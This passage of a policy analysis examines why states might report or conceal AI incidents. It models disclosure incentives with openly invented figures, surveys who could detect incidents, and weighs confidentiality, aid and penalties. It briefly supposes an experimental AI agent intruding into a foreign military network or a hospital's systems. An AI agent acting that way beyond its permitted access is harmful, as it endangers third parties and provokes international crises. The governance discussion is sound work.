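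Liability adds to r. Victims can use a detailed report to identify whom to sue, and prosecutors can use it as evidence. It could also support a claim against the government by showing when officials learned of the danger. The developer's lawyers will raise the risk of lawsuits and prosecution before any official has to consider the government's own liability, so a company may stay silent even where its government would have passed on the warning.

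Military secrecy is harder to overcome, because customers and courts may never learn that a military AI system existed. Barnett expects governments may refuse to let inspectors see the AI chips at sensitive military sites or examine classified research. An incident report from such a site could reveal what the military was testing. Russia said little about the explosion at Nyonoksa, which shows how a state can put a weapons programme ahead of disclosure.

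The greatest danger in warning another state is that it will not believe the event was an accident. If an experimental American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, an admission would confirm where the agent came from but would not prove that nobody had sent it. An official in Washington might reasonably fear that the warning would start the crisis it was meant to prevent.

Staying silent also risks having an accident mistaken for an attack. If Chinese engineers found the agent and traced it to an American company, the lack of a warning would look suspicious. Suppose the victim would treat an accident as an attack 10% of the time if it was admitted, and 50% of the time if the victim traced it without any explanation. Admission is then safer if the chance of being traced exceeds 20%. These figures are invented, but the argument depends only on the victim being more suspicious of an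 intruder it had to identify itself. If the victim could not trace the agent, it might blame a third country.

An early explanation is also more convincing than a late one, because the same explanation would sound like an excuse if it came after the victim had gone public.

### Who could detect an AI incident

Radioactive material crosses borders on its own, and laboratories on the other side can identify it. But q still depends on somebody both noticing the event and tracing it to a state. Dozens of countries detected the ruthenium cloud of 2017, but no state ever admitted to being its source. If the chance of noticing an accident were 0.9 and the chance of then tracing it were 0.5, q would be 0.45.

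AI has no shared network of monitoring stations. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) treat who can detect what as the basis of any warning system, because a trigger is useless if it depends on data that nobody holds. Several outside sources could supply some of the necessary data.

**Victims' logs** are the closest equivalent to a radiation reading. A server can record when an intruder arrived, which address it used and what commands it ran, but someone has to check these records before the system deletes them. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems but needed the developer to identify the source. An address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and a log may not show whether a person or an AI agent chose the commands.

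Logs also don't help when the harm leaves no victim to examine them. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, as Barnett notes, and fit on a portable drive. If a government concealed the theft of a similar model, foreign engineers would have nothing to measure until somebody used the copy.

**Outside evaluators** can see evidence that victims cannot, including a model's behaviour in tests and the developer's own records, but only where the developer or a law gives them access. An evaluator who tests a finished model may never learn of an accident during training, and one who depends on the company for future access has a reason not to embarrass it. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent an evaluator from telling a foreign government. A contract requiring disclosure of serious incidents to a named authority would partly solve this problem, though the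 authority could still keep the report secret.

**Whistleblowers** may know about both the accident and the decision to hide it, which makes them the best source on concealment. But they are few, and they risk their careers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with power to act. It covers staff who assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who found the problem by chance might not be protected. It also would not protect anyone who went directly to the affected state. If the project is classified, telling a foreign government could be a crime.

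**Intelligence services** can intercept messages, recruit sources and compare an intrusion with earlier ones, all without the developer's permission. Barnett suggests that they could search for secret training operations, and that a hidden programme would be hard to staff unnoticed because there are few leading researchers. But smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply records that analysts use, and finding a secret data centre does not reveal what went wrong inside it. A service that finds evidence may keep quiet to protect its source, and the accused government can deny anything the service will not publish. Most countries that AI could harm have no service capable of watching a frontier developer.

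These sources work better together. If each of the four had an independent 15% chance of exposing a concealed incident, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 48%, above the 40% threshold at which concealment stops being worthwhile in the first example. A secret military laboratory would probably admit no outside evaluators, and its whistleblowers could face prosecution. That would leave only logs and intelligence, lowering the chance to about 28% and making concealment worthwhile again. These figures are made up, and real sources are not independent, since victims often learn from an insider's tip which logs to check.

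Requiring states to report dangers they detect from abroad could make concealment easier to discover. Under the health regulations, states must tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about dangers abroad that they discover through imported cases or contaminated goods. A hub for AI warnings could collect signs of a foreign intrusion in the same way, and ask its members to search their logs for the same addresses and commands. One unexplained visit to a server proves little, but an intrusion would be much harder to deny if twelve countries had records of the same visit.

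### Lower costs, more help or heavier penalties

Governments can make reporting more attractive by changing any term in the inequality. The table uses the invented values from the start of the section and changes one at a time.

| Remedy | r | a | s | q must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Confidential reports | 7 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 |
| More help | 10 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
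| Heavier penalties | 10 | 2 | 32 | 0.25 |

Cutting the loss from reporting by 3 has the same effect as raising the penalty for concealment by 12. A government that reports is certain to suffer the loss, but one that conceals is penalized only if it is caught. When detection is weak, raising the penalty therefore does much less than cutting the loss from reporting by the same amount.

Confidentiality is the easiest of these to arrange. WHO does not normally share a government's notification with all other states until a condition such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread is met. The Panel criticised the rules on confidentiality and verification for slowing the system. An AI treaty could avoid some of that delay by requiring that the affected state receive full details at once and that warnings to other states omit the developer's name. This would reduce the commercial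 damage, but it would not help a government that feared the affected state more than its competitors.

Protection has to cover the reporting state as well as the people who speak up. Governments could promise not to suspend a developer's service merely because the developer's home state had reported an accident, and to review any restriction after two weeks. Omicron is a reason to doubt such promises, because governments imposed travel bans even though the International Health Regulations already limited what they could do. With a fixed review date, they would at least have had to justify the bans once the variant was spreading at home.

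Aviation has a stronger tradition of protecting reports. The international rules on air accidents require investigators to look for causes without assigning blame, and Gomez and colleagues cite them as a precedent for reporting near misses. For AI, the law could bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed report against the company that filed it, while leaving them free to use other evidence. Victims should keep their right to compensation, so that a developer that breaks into a hospital's network can't avoid liability by reporting it.

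Mutual help would matter most after a theft. If someone has copied a model's weights, the state of origin cannot search data centres in other countries, but the governments there can. The prospect of that help gives even the United States a reason to warn them, which an offer of technical advice probably would not. Poorer states would gain more from ordinary help, such as specialists to examine a damaged system and money to replace it.

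Some experts favour penalties. One quoted in PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* doubted that inspections would be enough without some form of sanction. Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist, told PBS that the Panel's plan gave WHO "no real power to enforce state compliance". *The Pandemic Convention We Need Now* instead calls for "incentives and not punishment" for transparent reporting. The two positions are compatible if penalties apply only to concealment.

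Governments can fine companies for hiding accidents much more easily than they can punish each other. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a penalty imposed by the other. Penalties can also prolong silence, because a government that has hidden an accident for a month would have to admit the delay as well. Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, and many reduce the fine for a member that comes forward before they have proof. An AI treaty could likewise waive most of the penalty for a late report that arrives before the victim or anyone else has traced the incident.
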